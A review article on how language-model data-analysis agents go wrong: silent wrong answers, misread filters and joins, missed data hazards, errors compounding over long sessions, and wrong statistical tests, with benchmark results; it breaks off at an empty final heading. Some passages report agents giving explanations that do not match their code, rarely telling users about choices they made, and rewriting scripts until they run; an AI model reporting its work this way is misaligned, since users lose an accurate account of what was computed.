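# Error patterns of language-model agents in data analysis and scientific computing

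## What a data-analysis agent does and what a successful run shows

A data-analysis agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, repeatedly writes code, has it run, reads the output and decides the next step. A user supplies a question in ordinary language and some data files, and receives a number, a table, a trained predictive model or a written report. The software that runs the model's code, holds its files and returns the output is called the harness. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "data agent" for systems whose later steps can depend on earlier results, which excludes a program that only turns a question into a single database query. The people who receive the results include analysts, clinicians and auditors. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *Trace Integrity for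 LLM Data Agents* that many of them cannot reconstruct the computation behind a result.

### One request through the loop

Dutta and Moharir use the example of a business analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. Suppose the files are a customer table, a revenue table and a document that explains the columns. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name, from Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST, in enough detail to follow this request through its steps.

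DS-STAR first has a language model write a short script for each data file that loads the file and prints its main properties, such as column names and data types. This printout serves as the file's description in later steps. A planner, which is the language model with its own instructions, then proposes a single first step, such as loading the customer table. A coder turns the plan into a script, and the harness runs it. A verifier, also a language model, receives the question, plan, code and output, and judges whether they are sufficient or insufficient. If the verdict is "insufficient", a router either requests another step or identifies a faulty one. DS-STAR discards a faulty step and everything after it, then plans again from that point. If the script crashes, a debugger rewrites it using the error message and the file descriptions. The loop ends at the first "sufficient" verdict or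 after 20 rounds, and a final model call puts the answer into the required format, such as two decimal places. For open-ended questions, an extended version breaks the request into sub-questions, answers each through the same loop, and writes a report that cites the answers.

Revision is routine. On DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about financial data, DS-STAR with Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 3.0 rounds for an easy question and 5.6 for a hard one, and 98% of the hard questions took at least one revision. It answered 87.5% of the easy questions and 45.2% of the hard ones correctly, although a verifier checked every round. A verifier can miss an error if it misinterprets the question in the same way as the coder. For example, if both wrongly take "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter, the code passes.

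Nam and colleagues also ran a version without the verifier, which wrote the whole plan at once and treated code as correct if it ran without crashing. Accuracy on the hard questions fell to 34.7%. Because this version also removed step-by-step planning, the comparison does not isolate the verifier's effect, but it does suggest that an agent should not stop just because its code runs without crashing.

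### What the request leaves open

The analyst's question fixes less than it appears to. Before it can compute anything, the agent has to settle most of the following, and a request for a statistical test or a prediction adds the rest:

- The source. Two files may both hold revenue, one before refunds and one after.
- The rows. Someone has to define an active customer, and "last quarter" may mean the calendar quarter or the company's fiscal quarter.
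- The meaning of each column. A column headed "region" may hold the customer's region or that of the sales office.
- The unit. One table may record dollars and the other thousands of dollars.
- The method. Total revenue and revenue per customer can put different regions on top. If the analyst goes on to ask whether two regions really differ, the agent also needs a statistical test. A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect or no difference, and yields a p-value: the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. That probability is only right under the test's assumptions, for example that the rows are independent of one another, and the software will usually print a p-value whether they hold or not.
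- The validation. Had the analyst asked which customers will leave next year, the agent would fit a predictive model on one part of the rows, the training set, and measure its accuracy on rows that it had kept aside, the test set. The measurement means little if there is leakage, that is, if building or scoring the model uses information that would be unavailable when someone applies it to new cases.
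- The wording of the claim. "Region A had the highest average last quarter" reports a computation. "Customers in region A are worth more" goes beyond it, and a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the computed results support is an overclaim.

For some of these choices, the files contain the one right answer, but others have several defensible answers. Zhou and colleagues observe that a data-science task rarely has a single canonical analysis. When several options are defensible, a reader needs to know which one the agent took, and ideally the agent asks before choosing.

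*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask when a task is ambiguous. The study altered 51 prediction tasks so that they no longer specified which column to predict. In a bike-sharing task, for example, the original instruction is to predict the column "count". The altered version renames that column "val_1", adds an invented column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and tells the agent to predict "value". Five models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5) predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks.

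A coin toss would also pick the wrong column about half the time, because Stoisser and colleagues built the second column so that nothing in the data shows which one they meant. It is more telling that in at most 4% of runs the final answer included a notice that would have let the user correct the choice. When the agents could ask a truthful source one question before starting, the wrong-column rate fell to between 2% and 24%. Some models can tell when to ask, at least for this kind of gap. Under instructions that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and in none of the clear ones. Under the same kind of instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked in a separate set of 61 tasks where the measure of success was missing. Stoisser and colleagues made these gaps on purpose, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

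### What stops a program and what does not

Data analysis code is often written in Python or R. A program in either language stops with an error message, called an exception, when it cannot carry out an instruction. Typical causes are an undefined name, an attempt to add text to a number, a request for a column that the table lacks, or two arrays with incompatible shapes.

*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) introduces DSDBench, a benchmark of faulty data-science scripts. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o plant errors in working scripts and collected more faulty scripts from a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 741 scripts with a single error, 224 stop with a ValueError (an input of the right type with unusable content), 140 with a KeyError (usually a missing column), 94 with a TypeError and 68 with a NameError. These proportions reflect how the errors were produced,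 so they are weak evidence of how often agents make each kind.

One of the scripts predicts an employment figure. It puts 70% of the rows into a training set and 30% into a test set, fits a linear regression on the training set, and should then predict the outcomes of the test rows. The planted error makes it predict the outcomes of the training rows instead. That line runs, but Python stops at the next one, where the script compares its predictions with the true outcomes of the test rows, with the error "Found input variables with inconsistent numbers of samples". Yang and colleagues count 356 scripts out of 741 in which the crash occurs on a different line from the faulty one.

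The exception occurred because the comparison function checks that its two inputs have the same length. If the script had divided an even number of rows into two equal halves, the lengths would have matched, and the script would have returned an accuracy figure that compared the predictions for one group of rows with the outcomes of the other. Plain arithmetic in R does not require equal lengths. If a program subtracts a short list of numbers from a longer one, R repeats the short list until it matches the longer one's length, and gives a warning only if the longer length is not a multiple of the shorter.

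Another planted error in the same script overwrites the input column with the outcome column. The script crashes here too, but only because the original outcome column has missing entries, which the regression cannot accept. If the column had been complete, the script would have predicted the outcome from itself and reported an almost perfect score because of this leakage.

A column of ages might contain the entries 34, 41, 29, 52 and −9, where the data collectors wrote −9 for an unknown age. The four real ages average 39, but a script that averages the whole column returns (34 + 41 + 29 + 52 − 9) / 5 = 29.4. The script runs without an error because all five entries are numbers, and 29.4 is a plausible average age. The study's documentation explains what −9 means, but Python and R don't read it when they average a column.

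The outcome is a silent error, a wrong result delivered in normal form with no exception and no warning from the agent. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to wrong choices of source, scope, column meaning or statistical definition. In its audit of DS-STAR running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, silent errors made up about 70% of the runs that scored zero. A programmer can turn some of them into exceptions with a runtime check, a test that stops the analysis or warns when it breaks a stated expectation. The check "No age is below 0 or above 120" would have caught the −9 but not a missing-value code of 99, which gives an average of 51.

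DSDBench deliberately excludes errors that don't cause a crash. Yang and colleagues discarded every faulty script that ran to the end, because a crash gives them a definite line and message to score against, and they left silent errors to future work. They kept only the hard tasks from one source benchmark because errors planted in its easy and medium tasks rarely raised an exception, which suggests that a fair amount of broken analysis code runs without crashing.

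Exceptions are also easier for an agent to fix, because the error message gives it something to work on. In a small trial by Yang and colleagues, a coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could run the code and retry without limit. It got nearly 100% of the single-error scripts to work, often by rewriting large parts of them. A successful run shows that the interpreter could carry out every instruction on the files it had. If the agent rewrote large parts of the script, the run does not show that the script still performs the original analysis.

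### How benchmarks score an agent

A run that finishes without errors shows little about whether the analysis is correct, so benchmarks need another standard. The most common is an answer key, a reference result that the benchmark compares with the agent's output. Answer keys are easy to use and give repeatable scores, but they sometimes reject correct results and accept wrong ones.

An automatic scorer can reject a right answer. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic labels in agent evaluation, found that a Llama model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry runs, and that 17 of those 25 gave the correct value in the surrounding prose. The scorer also needed a special rule for units to match answers such as "192 million". Tasks that leave choices open to the analyst are harder to score. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo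 and Pacchiardi, 2025), a survey of evaluation tools, notes that many benchmarks score agents against what a human analyst produced even though there is no single correct output, so an agent that makes a different but defensible choice is marked wrong.

Checking answers against a key can also miss a wrong computation that produces the right answer. Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 questions about databases from the BIRD Mini-Dev benchmark and had it write queries in SQL, the standard database language. They then compared the structure of each query with that of a reference query, looking at the tables it joined, the rows it kept and the quantity it computed. With the simplest instructions, the model answered 20 questions correctly, but 11 of those 20 queries failed the structural check. A query that omits a filter, for example, can still return the expected value if the rows it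 should have excluded don't change the result, but it may return a wrong value after the next database update. The sample is small (the 95% interval for the failing share runs from 31.5% to 76.9%), and some of the 11 queries may be correct, because the check also rejects correct queries when it cannot establish that they are equivalent to the reference.

When no single value can serve as the answer key, benchmarks use a rubric, which is a list of criteria or a scale that a person or a language model applies. DSDBench needs one because a model can describe an exception correctly without using Python's wording. GPT-4o grades each description from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and 0.75 or more counts as correct. The criteria are vaguer for whole reports. Nam and colleagues had language models grade reports for content and formatting and choose between pairs of them, and the models preferred the extended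 DS-STAR's reports to a rival's in over 88% of cases. Such a preference is weak evidence about the numbers in a report, because a judge can prefer a well-organized report whose averages include the −9s. Graders can also make mistakes. To guard against this in their 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues took the majority verdict from five calls to a language-model judge and had a person verify it. When they used another developer's model as the judge, the share of runs judged to have pursued the wrong objective changed by at most 4 percentage points.

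The most thorough method is an expert audit, in which someone who knows the subject reads the run record. This record consists of the code, logs, data files and intermediate outputs that the agent leaves behind, but not its final report. An auditor can find the −9 in the age column or the calendar quarter in the filter if the record is complete and the auditor knows what the column means. Reading takes time, so auditors have to choose which runs to read, and they can find errors only in those. Yan and colleagues examined only runs with a score of zero and sorted the silent errors among them by type, from wrong row selection to fabricated data. They would not have examined a run like Dutta and Moharir's 11, in which a doubtful query gave a correct answer.

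## Misread columns, filters and joins in data-analysis benchmarks

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues published an audit of DS-STAR, the agent whose loop the previous section described. They ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three public benchmarks. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8%) ended in a silent error, meaning that DS-STAR returned a wrong answer that a user would have no particular reason to doubt. It returned no answer, which a user would notice, on only 84 tasks.

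### The tasks

KramaBench has 104 tasks from archaeology, astronomy, biomedicine, environmental science, law and wildfire research. They draw on data lakes, which are large collections of files in mixed formats, not organised for the task. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) reports about 1,500 tables in the astronomy part alone. An agent therefore has to find the right files before analysing them, unless evaluators supply them.

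Of DA-Code's 500 tasks, 300 are exploratory analysis, such as summaries, statistics and charts. The rest are machine learning and data wrangling (cleaning, reshaping and combining raw files). DABStep has 450 financial questions that draw on documents as well as tables, and 378 of them are classed as hard.

These tasks are small by business standards. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *AgenticDataBench* that a KramaBench task averages 34 lines of solution code and 16 MB of data, and a DA-Code task averages 85 lines and 23 MB. The 344 tasks in their own benchmark average 114 lines and 493 MB. Of these, 102 come from the daily business of Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology company where most of the researchers work. Longer solutions give an agent more chances to make mistakes, so DS-STAR's error rate might well be higher on tasks of that size. A recurring step in the Ant Group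 tasks is filling missing values with −1, which a later script can average into a result as easily as the −9 in the column of ages.

### Five kinds of silent error

Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one main category. DS-STAR delivered a result on 970 tasks, and 41.8% of those results were silent errors. The most common category was wrong scope or selection, at 17.6% of delivered results. In these cases the agent uses the wrong rows, columns or files. It might analyze all customers when the question is about active ones, or draw the boundary of a patient cohort in the wrong place, as in the eye-disease analysis discussed later. Wrong transformations, in which the agent reshapes or combines tables incorrectly, made up another 12.4%. The other three categories (wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data) account for the remaining 11.8%, by subtraction.

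Joins are the clearest example of how a transformation can go wrong without raising an exception. A join combines two tables by pairing their rows, normally those with the same value in a shared column, called the key. In one task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, matched by rank, which should have produced five rows. The agent merged the rankings without specifying how to match their rows, so the software paired every row of one table with every row of the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows. Each entry appeared five times, so an average over any column would still be right, but a sum would be five times too large.

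In another case, an agent lost a year of data through an inner join, which keeps a row only if its key occurs in both tables. For example, if a table of wildfires covers 2015 to 2020 and a table of rainfall has no row for 2018, an inner join on year drops the 2018 fires from every later total. Python and SQL give no warning because an inner join is meant to drop unmatched rows.

Filters fail in a similar way when they use different wording from the column. If a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" matches nothing and gives a count of 0 customers, which could be a valid count. A filter for "United States" or "Canada" is worse, because it returns the Canadian rows, which makes the missing US rows easier to overlook.

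### Checks on joins and filters

Yan and colleagues built a harness, RADAR, to catch such conflicts before later steps depend on them. The agent submits each step as an operation of a declared type, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running an SQL query, and names the tables the step uses. RADAR records what each operation returned, including column names, row counts and any values found by inspection. Its runtime checks compare each new query with these records.

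One RADAR check rejects any query that names a column missing from every input table. Another rejects a query that combines two tables of several rows each without a pairing condition, unless the agent states that every combination is intended. In the ranking task, the second check stopped the merge before it ran, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

The check on filter values needs more care. An agent that has looked at the first hundred rows of a column and found only "USA" and "Canada" cannot conclude that "United States" is absent, because it may first occur in row 5,000. RADAR therefore rejects a filter value only when it has a complete list of the column's values. Let d be the number of different non-empty values in the column, L the list that an inspection returned, and τ a limit on how many values RADAR will list. The list counts as complete if

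0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d,

that is, if the column has at least one value but no more than τ, and L contains all d of them without repeats. If d is 2 and the list is "USA, Canada", RADAR rejects the filter for "United States" and returns the two values, so that the agent can correct the wording. If d is 3 and the list shows two values, the third might be the one the agent wants, and the query goes ahead.

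This rule avoids blocking correct filters but lets some wrong ones through. It does not apply to a column with more than τ different values, which a column of customer names might have, or to a column the agent never inspected.

Some conflicts are too uncertain to justify a rejection. A correct query can return no rows, so when a filter or join comes back empty, RADAR inspects the filter values and join keys and sends its findings to the agent along with the empty table. The agent then decides whether to accept the result. The lost year was found in a similar way, since the gap was visible in output that RADAR had saved when the agent inspected the data.

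### What the checks changed

RADAR and DS-STAR ran on the same tasks with the same model. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without a delivered result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
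| Other three kinds together | 11.8% | 8.8% |

Transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, and errors of scope or selection fell from about 171 to 161. The two systems differ by 116 silent errors, and transformation errors account for roughly 80 of that difference.

The likely reason is that a bad join leaves a contradiction in the tables themselves. If joining two five-row tables produces 25 rows, a program can flag the mismatch without any knowledge of the subject. A wrong scope usually leaves no such contradiction. Suppose the business analyst's "last quarter" meant the fiscal quarter, but the agent filters for the calendar quarter. Every check passes because the column contains both sets of dates and the filter returns plenty of rows. Catching that error requires knowing what the analyst meant, and RADAR by design leaves the interpretation of the question to the language model.

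Better file search would not remove most of these errors, at least on KramaBench. When Yan and colleagues gave DS-STAR the right files, its score rose only from 0.484 to 0.580 out of 1. RADAR scored 0.723 when it had to find the files itself and 0.747 when it was given them. The human experts in KramaBench's own study scored 0.768.

The checks also depend on how well the agent has read the files beforehand. RADAR's second main component searches the files before the analysis starts and records which parts it has inspected. Removing this component while keeping the checks raised silent errors from 289 to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. With the search on and the checks off, there were 377. That version also lacked the feedback and the automatic repair of failed queries, so the increase from 289 is not due to the missing checks alone.

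RADAR's developers carried out the audit themselves and sorted a competitor's errors into categories that match their own design, which clearly weakens the comparison. All the error counts also come from a single model, and DS-STAR's accuracy depends heavily on the model used. It answered 22.8% of the hard DABStep questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 45.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its own developers' test. RADAR scored only slightly higher, 47.1%, with the DeepSeek model, so changing the model may help DS-STAR about as much as adding the checks would. On the easy questions, RADAR scored 80.6% and DS-STAR 86.1%.

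RADAR kept its lead on KramaBench with two other models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 0.738 and the best rival scored 0.610; with the older GPT-4.1-mini, the scores were 0.460 and 0.359. However, these overall scores don't show which kinds of error became rarer. The drop in transformation errors is large and has a clear mechanism, so it is probably real despite these doubts, but the two-point drop in scope errors may be noise.

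### Filters in a virus database

A study of virus databases suggests how to reduce scope errors. NCBI Virus, run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, is a public portal to viral genome sequences. Virologists mostly use its website, where they select filters such as host, country and collection date. Programs must use other interfaces, which offer only some of these filters. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 queries about 40 pathogens, with up to nine filters each, and determined the expected number of sequences by hand on the website. They then gave each query to six agents three times.

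Most of the authors work at universities and research institutes, and one works at Anthropic. HPI, the Potsdam institute whose researcher coordinated the project, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI provided tokens for using their models.

An answer counted as correct if the number of sequences matched exactly. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 16.9% of runs, GPT-5.2-pro in 67.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 83.2% and GPT-5.5 in 91.3%. Accuracy dropped sharply once a query had more than three or four filters. Agents returned too many sequences when they applied a filter incorrectly, and too few when they stopped partway through a long download, which arrives in batches of up to 1,000 records.

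*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website by one of the study's authors, describes a query for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between January and June 2014 and meeting some quality conditions. The sequence database's website returns 266. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three runs with the same prompt. The researchers used each set to build a family tree of the virus and estimate when the sampled viruses last had a common ancestor. The full set gives January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the two smallest sets gives 1922, which is implausible. The set of 106 gives April 2014, which looks reasonable, but the set contains no sequences from Guinea. Sonnet 4 was the weakest system tested, so the example illustrates the effect of such an error but is little evidence of how often current models make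 it.

Some errors come from misreading what the columns mean. One query asked for influenza A sequences from Korea that met several other conditions. The database has three, but their location field is empty and their region field contains "Asia". The word "Korea" appears only in the virus name, as in "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)". A filter on the location field therefore returns zero, which doesn't by itself reveal the error because zero is the right answer to some other queries. Listing every value in the location column wouldn't reveal it either, because "Korea" is in fact absent from that column.

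To avoid such problems, the researchers wrote gget virus, a program that reproduces the website's filters. Given a place name, it searches the location, the region and the virus name. When they instructed the agents to use it, accuracy rose to between 90.0% and 99.7%, and Sonnet 4 went from 16.9% to 92.8%. The most common remaining error was an agent wrongly filtering the program's correct output a second time.

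This gain needs some discounting because gget virus imitates the website that supplied the answer key, so the program agrees with the key almost by design. The experiment mainly shows that agents can use a tool in which specialists have already defined what each filter means. Matching the count also doesn't prove that an agent retrieved the right sequences. The need for the tool is shrinking too, and Luebbert herself thinks its benefit may soon approach zero as models improve, although she would still prefer a fixed tool because it is cheaper and easier to audit.

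### Noticing a hazard and handling it

Specialists can build tools only for the hazards they foresee, so an agent working with unfamiliar files has to notice and handle hazards itself. *Radar* (2025), a benchmark of 2,980 table-question pairs unrelated to the harness of the same name, found that leading models did decently on clean tables but much worse after the researchers introduced faults into the data. The lower scores could mean that the models missed the faults or that they noticed them but handled them badly.

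Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, written no earlier than May 2026, separately scores whether an agent prepares data correctly and whether it mentions hazards in the data. Its benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten groups of data-preparation tasks built on real datasets about subjects such as river flow, climate and food inspections. Each group includes one task without hints and others whose instructions point to a particular hazard in the same data. One part of the scorer compares the prepared data with reference values. Another searches the agent's written answer for keywords that show it mentioned the hazard. A run passes only if the data are correct and the answer includes the required warnings.

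An unusual file layout is one hazard. A file on the S&P 500 share index lists all the member companies for each date in a single comma-separated string. A program that expects one company per column could read only the first name in each row, then produce a tidy table of that company's monthly returns labelled as returns for the whole index.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 57% of the hazards that the instructions did not point to and 76% of those that they did. Chen and Arifuzzaman put the model into a harness that makes it write a plan of its goals, input files and expected outputs before it starts, and check its answer afterwards. The two rates rose to 74% and 93%. The share of runs that passed, meaning that they had correct data, all required warnings and a valid submission, rose from 46% to 62%. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that many warnings are missing because no step in the agent's loop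 requires them. That seems right for Haiku 4.5, but two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from the same harness.

Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the rise in the average task score to the plan, which was made before the analysis began, and 6% to retries after the final check. Another 48% came from the new harness accepting answers that the old one had rejected for an extra layer of formatting, so the rise in the score overstates the improvement in analysis. The shares add up to more than 100% because the new harness lowered the score in some cases. The rise in warnings is a separate measurement.

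How often the models missed a hazard depended heavily on the kind of hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a necessary unit conversion in all 19 runs where one arose, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 18 of 19. When the documentation described a different file format from the one in the folder, Sonnet missed the mismatch in 18 of 19 runs and Haiku in 18 of 18. An average rate for noticing hazards hides this difference, and a user who has seen an agent convert units reliably can't infer that it will also notice when the documentation doesn't match the files.

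Keyword scoring is also weak because an agent can use the right words without acting on them. In one food-inspection run, GPT-4o-mini repeated the documentation's vocabulary in its explanation, but its code did not follow the documented policy. The separate check on the data is meant to catch such cases, but a user who reads only the explanation doesn't have that check.

### Errors carried through a long session

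In most benchmarks, each question starts a new session. In ordinary work, an analyst keeps a session open for hours, and a table with a missing year may affect a dozen later answers. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 such sessions, built from public notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. A session has 33 requests on average, and each request depends on results from about 11 requests earlier.

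In one session, the agent ranks countries as markets for Netflix. At the 18th request, the user changes the minimum length of a "long film" for that question only, so the agent has to return to the old cutoff afterwards. At the 24th, the user asks for the current top markets with their scores from the 12th request, before the analysis included a penalty. The agent can write flawless code and still make the same scope error by using the wrong version of a table from its own earlier results.

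Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48.45% of answers correct on average. GPT-5.4 reached 43.50%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.56%, Kimi K2.6 39.72% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 31.97%. Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first. Some of that drop reflects harder questions, not only session length, because early requests mostly set up tables and later ones revise and combine them. Xu and colleagues also removed reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the final wording of the requests, though some users might repeat them.

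Between 52% and 69% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, came from mishandling earlier results. The largest group was cascade errors, in which the current step is correct but starts from a table that was already wrong. Another substantial group came from picking or restoring the wrong version of an analysis, and plain forgetting was less common. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, classified the errors, and its labels agreed fairly well with human auditors' labels (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

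The agents also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, 4.3 fewer on average by the end. They increasingly reused existing tables and did less checking, so an early mistake became harder to find as more answers came to depend on it. As a remedy, Xu and colleagues tried wiping all the stored tables and variables once during the session, which made the agent rebuild what it needed from the conversation. This helped slightly in sessions where the agent had been getting most or many of the later answers wrong, but it made results considerably worse in sessions where the agent had been getting more than 70% of them right.

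## Wrong statistical tests in P-Bench

An agent can select the right rows, join its tables correctly and still run a statistical test whose assumptions the data violate. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from economics, biology and medicine, to measure how often this happens. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the reference conclusion in 58.3% of runs, but it reached both that conclusion and a p-value close to the reference in only 30.5% of runs.

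### How a published analysis becomes a task

Each task gives the agent a research question, a description of the study and its columns, and one data file, but never names a test. The agent writes R code, looks at the output, and eventually returns a method, a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The tasks span 17 families of methods, none of which accounts for more than 19% of the benchmark, so an agent can't do well by running a t-test every time.

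One economics task uses data from a trial among older people living alone in Tamil Nadu, India, who received phone-based cognitive behavioural therapy, cash, both or neither. The agent has to test whether therapy alone reduced depression after three weeks. The trial measured each person up to three times, so the table has 3,009 rows for 1,113 people. The reference analysis uses a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. It gives a p-value of 0.876 and does not reject the null hypothesis.

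The answer keys come from analyses that Miao and colleagues ran. For economics papers, they ran the original researchers' deposited scripts. For biology papers, they rebuilt the analysis from the methods section, and for medicine they used worked analyses from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics course notes. They kept a claim only if the rerun matched the published decision, and reviewers trained in statistics checked every task. This guards against copying errors in the key, but a matching rerun doesn't rule out other reasonable analyses.

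The benchmark has 203 tasks labeled easy and 222 labeled hard. Some hard tasks need a method that is easy to misspecify. Cox regression, for example, models the time until an event such as death and usually assumes that the ratio of two groups' risks stays constant over time. An agent-written survival analysis discussed later left out the usual diagnostics. In other hard tasks, Miao and colleagues planted traps in the data that a trained statistician would look for, including outliers, unequal variances and clustered observations.

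### Right decision, wrong p-value

P-Bench scores each run in two ways. The Raw score requires only the right decision at 0.05. The Strict score also requires a p-value close to the one in the key. Because p-values crowd together near zero, Miao and colleagues first convert them to two-sided z-scores:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A run passes Strict if its decision is right and the two z-scores differ by less than 0.5.

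Suppose the key gives p = 0.04 and the agent reports 0.0001. Both values lead to rejecting the null hypothesis, so the run passes Raw. The z-scores are 2.05 and 3.89, so it fails Strict. To pass Strict with this key, the agent would have to report a p-value between about 0.011 and 0.05. The tolerance is much wider when there is little evidence of an effect. In the depression task, any p-value above about 0.51 passes.

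| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |

The figures are averages over three attempts at each task, and the scorer counts an unreadable answer as wrong. A coin toss would get about half of the decisions right, so a Raw score of 58.3% on the hard tasks is poor. More attempts help GPT-5.4 only a little. On 60.8% of the hard tasks, none of its three attempts passed Strict, which suggests that it tends to choose the same kind of analysis each time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 70.9% Raw on the easy tasks but got 93.1% of them right at least once in three attempts, so much of its shortfall comes from inconsistency.

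The Strict scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The published formula has no upper limit, so p-values of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵ (z-scores of about 6.5 and 8.0) count as a mismatch, although both support the same conclusion. The answer key for one medical task gives the p-value as 0.0001. If that came from "<0.0001", which some statistical software prints, an agent that reported the exact value could fail. When Miao and colleagues doubled the tolerance to 1, GPT-5.4's Strict scores rose to 72.6% and 38.4%, still far below its Raw scores.

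GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest proprietary model in the comparison, and later models may well do better. GPT-5.5 was far more accurate than GPT-5.2-pro on the virus-database queries described earlier, although retrieving records is a different skill from choosing a statistical test.

### One outlier, two conclusions

A small example shows how the choice of test can reverse a conclusion. Six patients have these values on two measurements:

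x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20

y = 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, 20

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.97, with a p-value of about 0.001. The Spearman correlation does the same calculation on ranks, so the sixth patient counts as the highest of six and the size of the gap to the fifth is irrelevant. The ranks of y are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, 6. The squared differences from the ranks of x add up to 14, and the correlation is

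1 − (6 × 14) / (6 × 35) = 0.6,

with a p-value of about 0.24. At the 0.05 level, Pearson rejects the null hypothesis and Spearman does not.

The sixth patient is responsible for the difference. Without that patient, both correlations are 0.3 and the p-value is 0.62. The Pearson p-value of 0.001 also depends on the assumption that the data scatter normally around a line, and there is little evidence for that in these six points. A permutation test of the same correlation doesn't need this assumption. The six y values can be arranged in 720 orders, and 41 of them give a correlation of at least 0.97. If x and y were unrelated, a correlation this high would turn up 5.7% of the time, not 0.1%. R's standard correlation test prints 0.001 without a warning.

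Miao and colleagues found the same mistake in a cancer task. The agent had to test whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of a tissue sample that consists of cancer cells. A few extreme tumours made the association highly significant in a linear regression, but it was not significant in a Spearman test. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers and still used linear regression, which in the terms of Chen and Arifuzzaman's benchmark is noticing a hazard without handling it.

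Outliers don't always justify switching to a rank-based test. An extreme value for a tumour may be correct, and a Spearman test can't estimate how much purity changes with each additional mutation. But if a conclusion depends on a handful of points, the agent should tell the reader, whichever test it uses.

### Unequal variances and clustered rows

The other traps make the standard error, the estimated uncertainty of a result, too small. Suppose a researcher compares 10 patients whose blood pressure readings have a standard deviation of 10 with 90 patients whose readings have a standard deviation of 2, and the averages differ by 3.5 points. Student's t-test assumes that both groups vary equally, so its estimate of the variation is weighted heavily toward the larger, less variable group. It gives a standard error of 1.19 and a p-value of 0.004. Welch's t-test estimates each group's variation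 separately and gives a standard error of 3.17 and a p-value of 0.30.

R's t-test function uses Welch's version by default, while the one in Python's SciPy library uses Student's. An agent that accepts the defaults can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same file in the two languages. Such differences are one reason P-Bench runs everything in R.

Clustering arises when rows belong together, such as repeated measurements of one person or pupils in one school. If each person contributes m rows and two rows from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a group's average is larger than a test for independent rows assumes by a factor of

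1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 10 measurements per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the true standard error is about 2.3 times the one the software prints. In a comparison of two groups of people, a z-score of 3.0 (p = 0.003) would shrink to about 1.3 (p = 0.20). The numbers don't have to look odd for this to happen, so the agent has to realise that a column of identifiers contains repeats and that they matter for the test.

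### What training fixed

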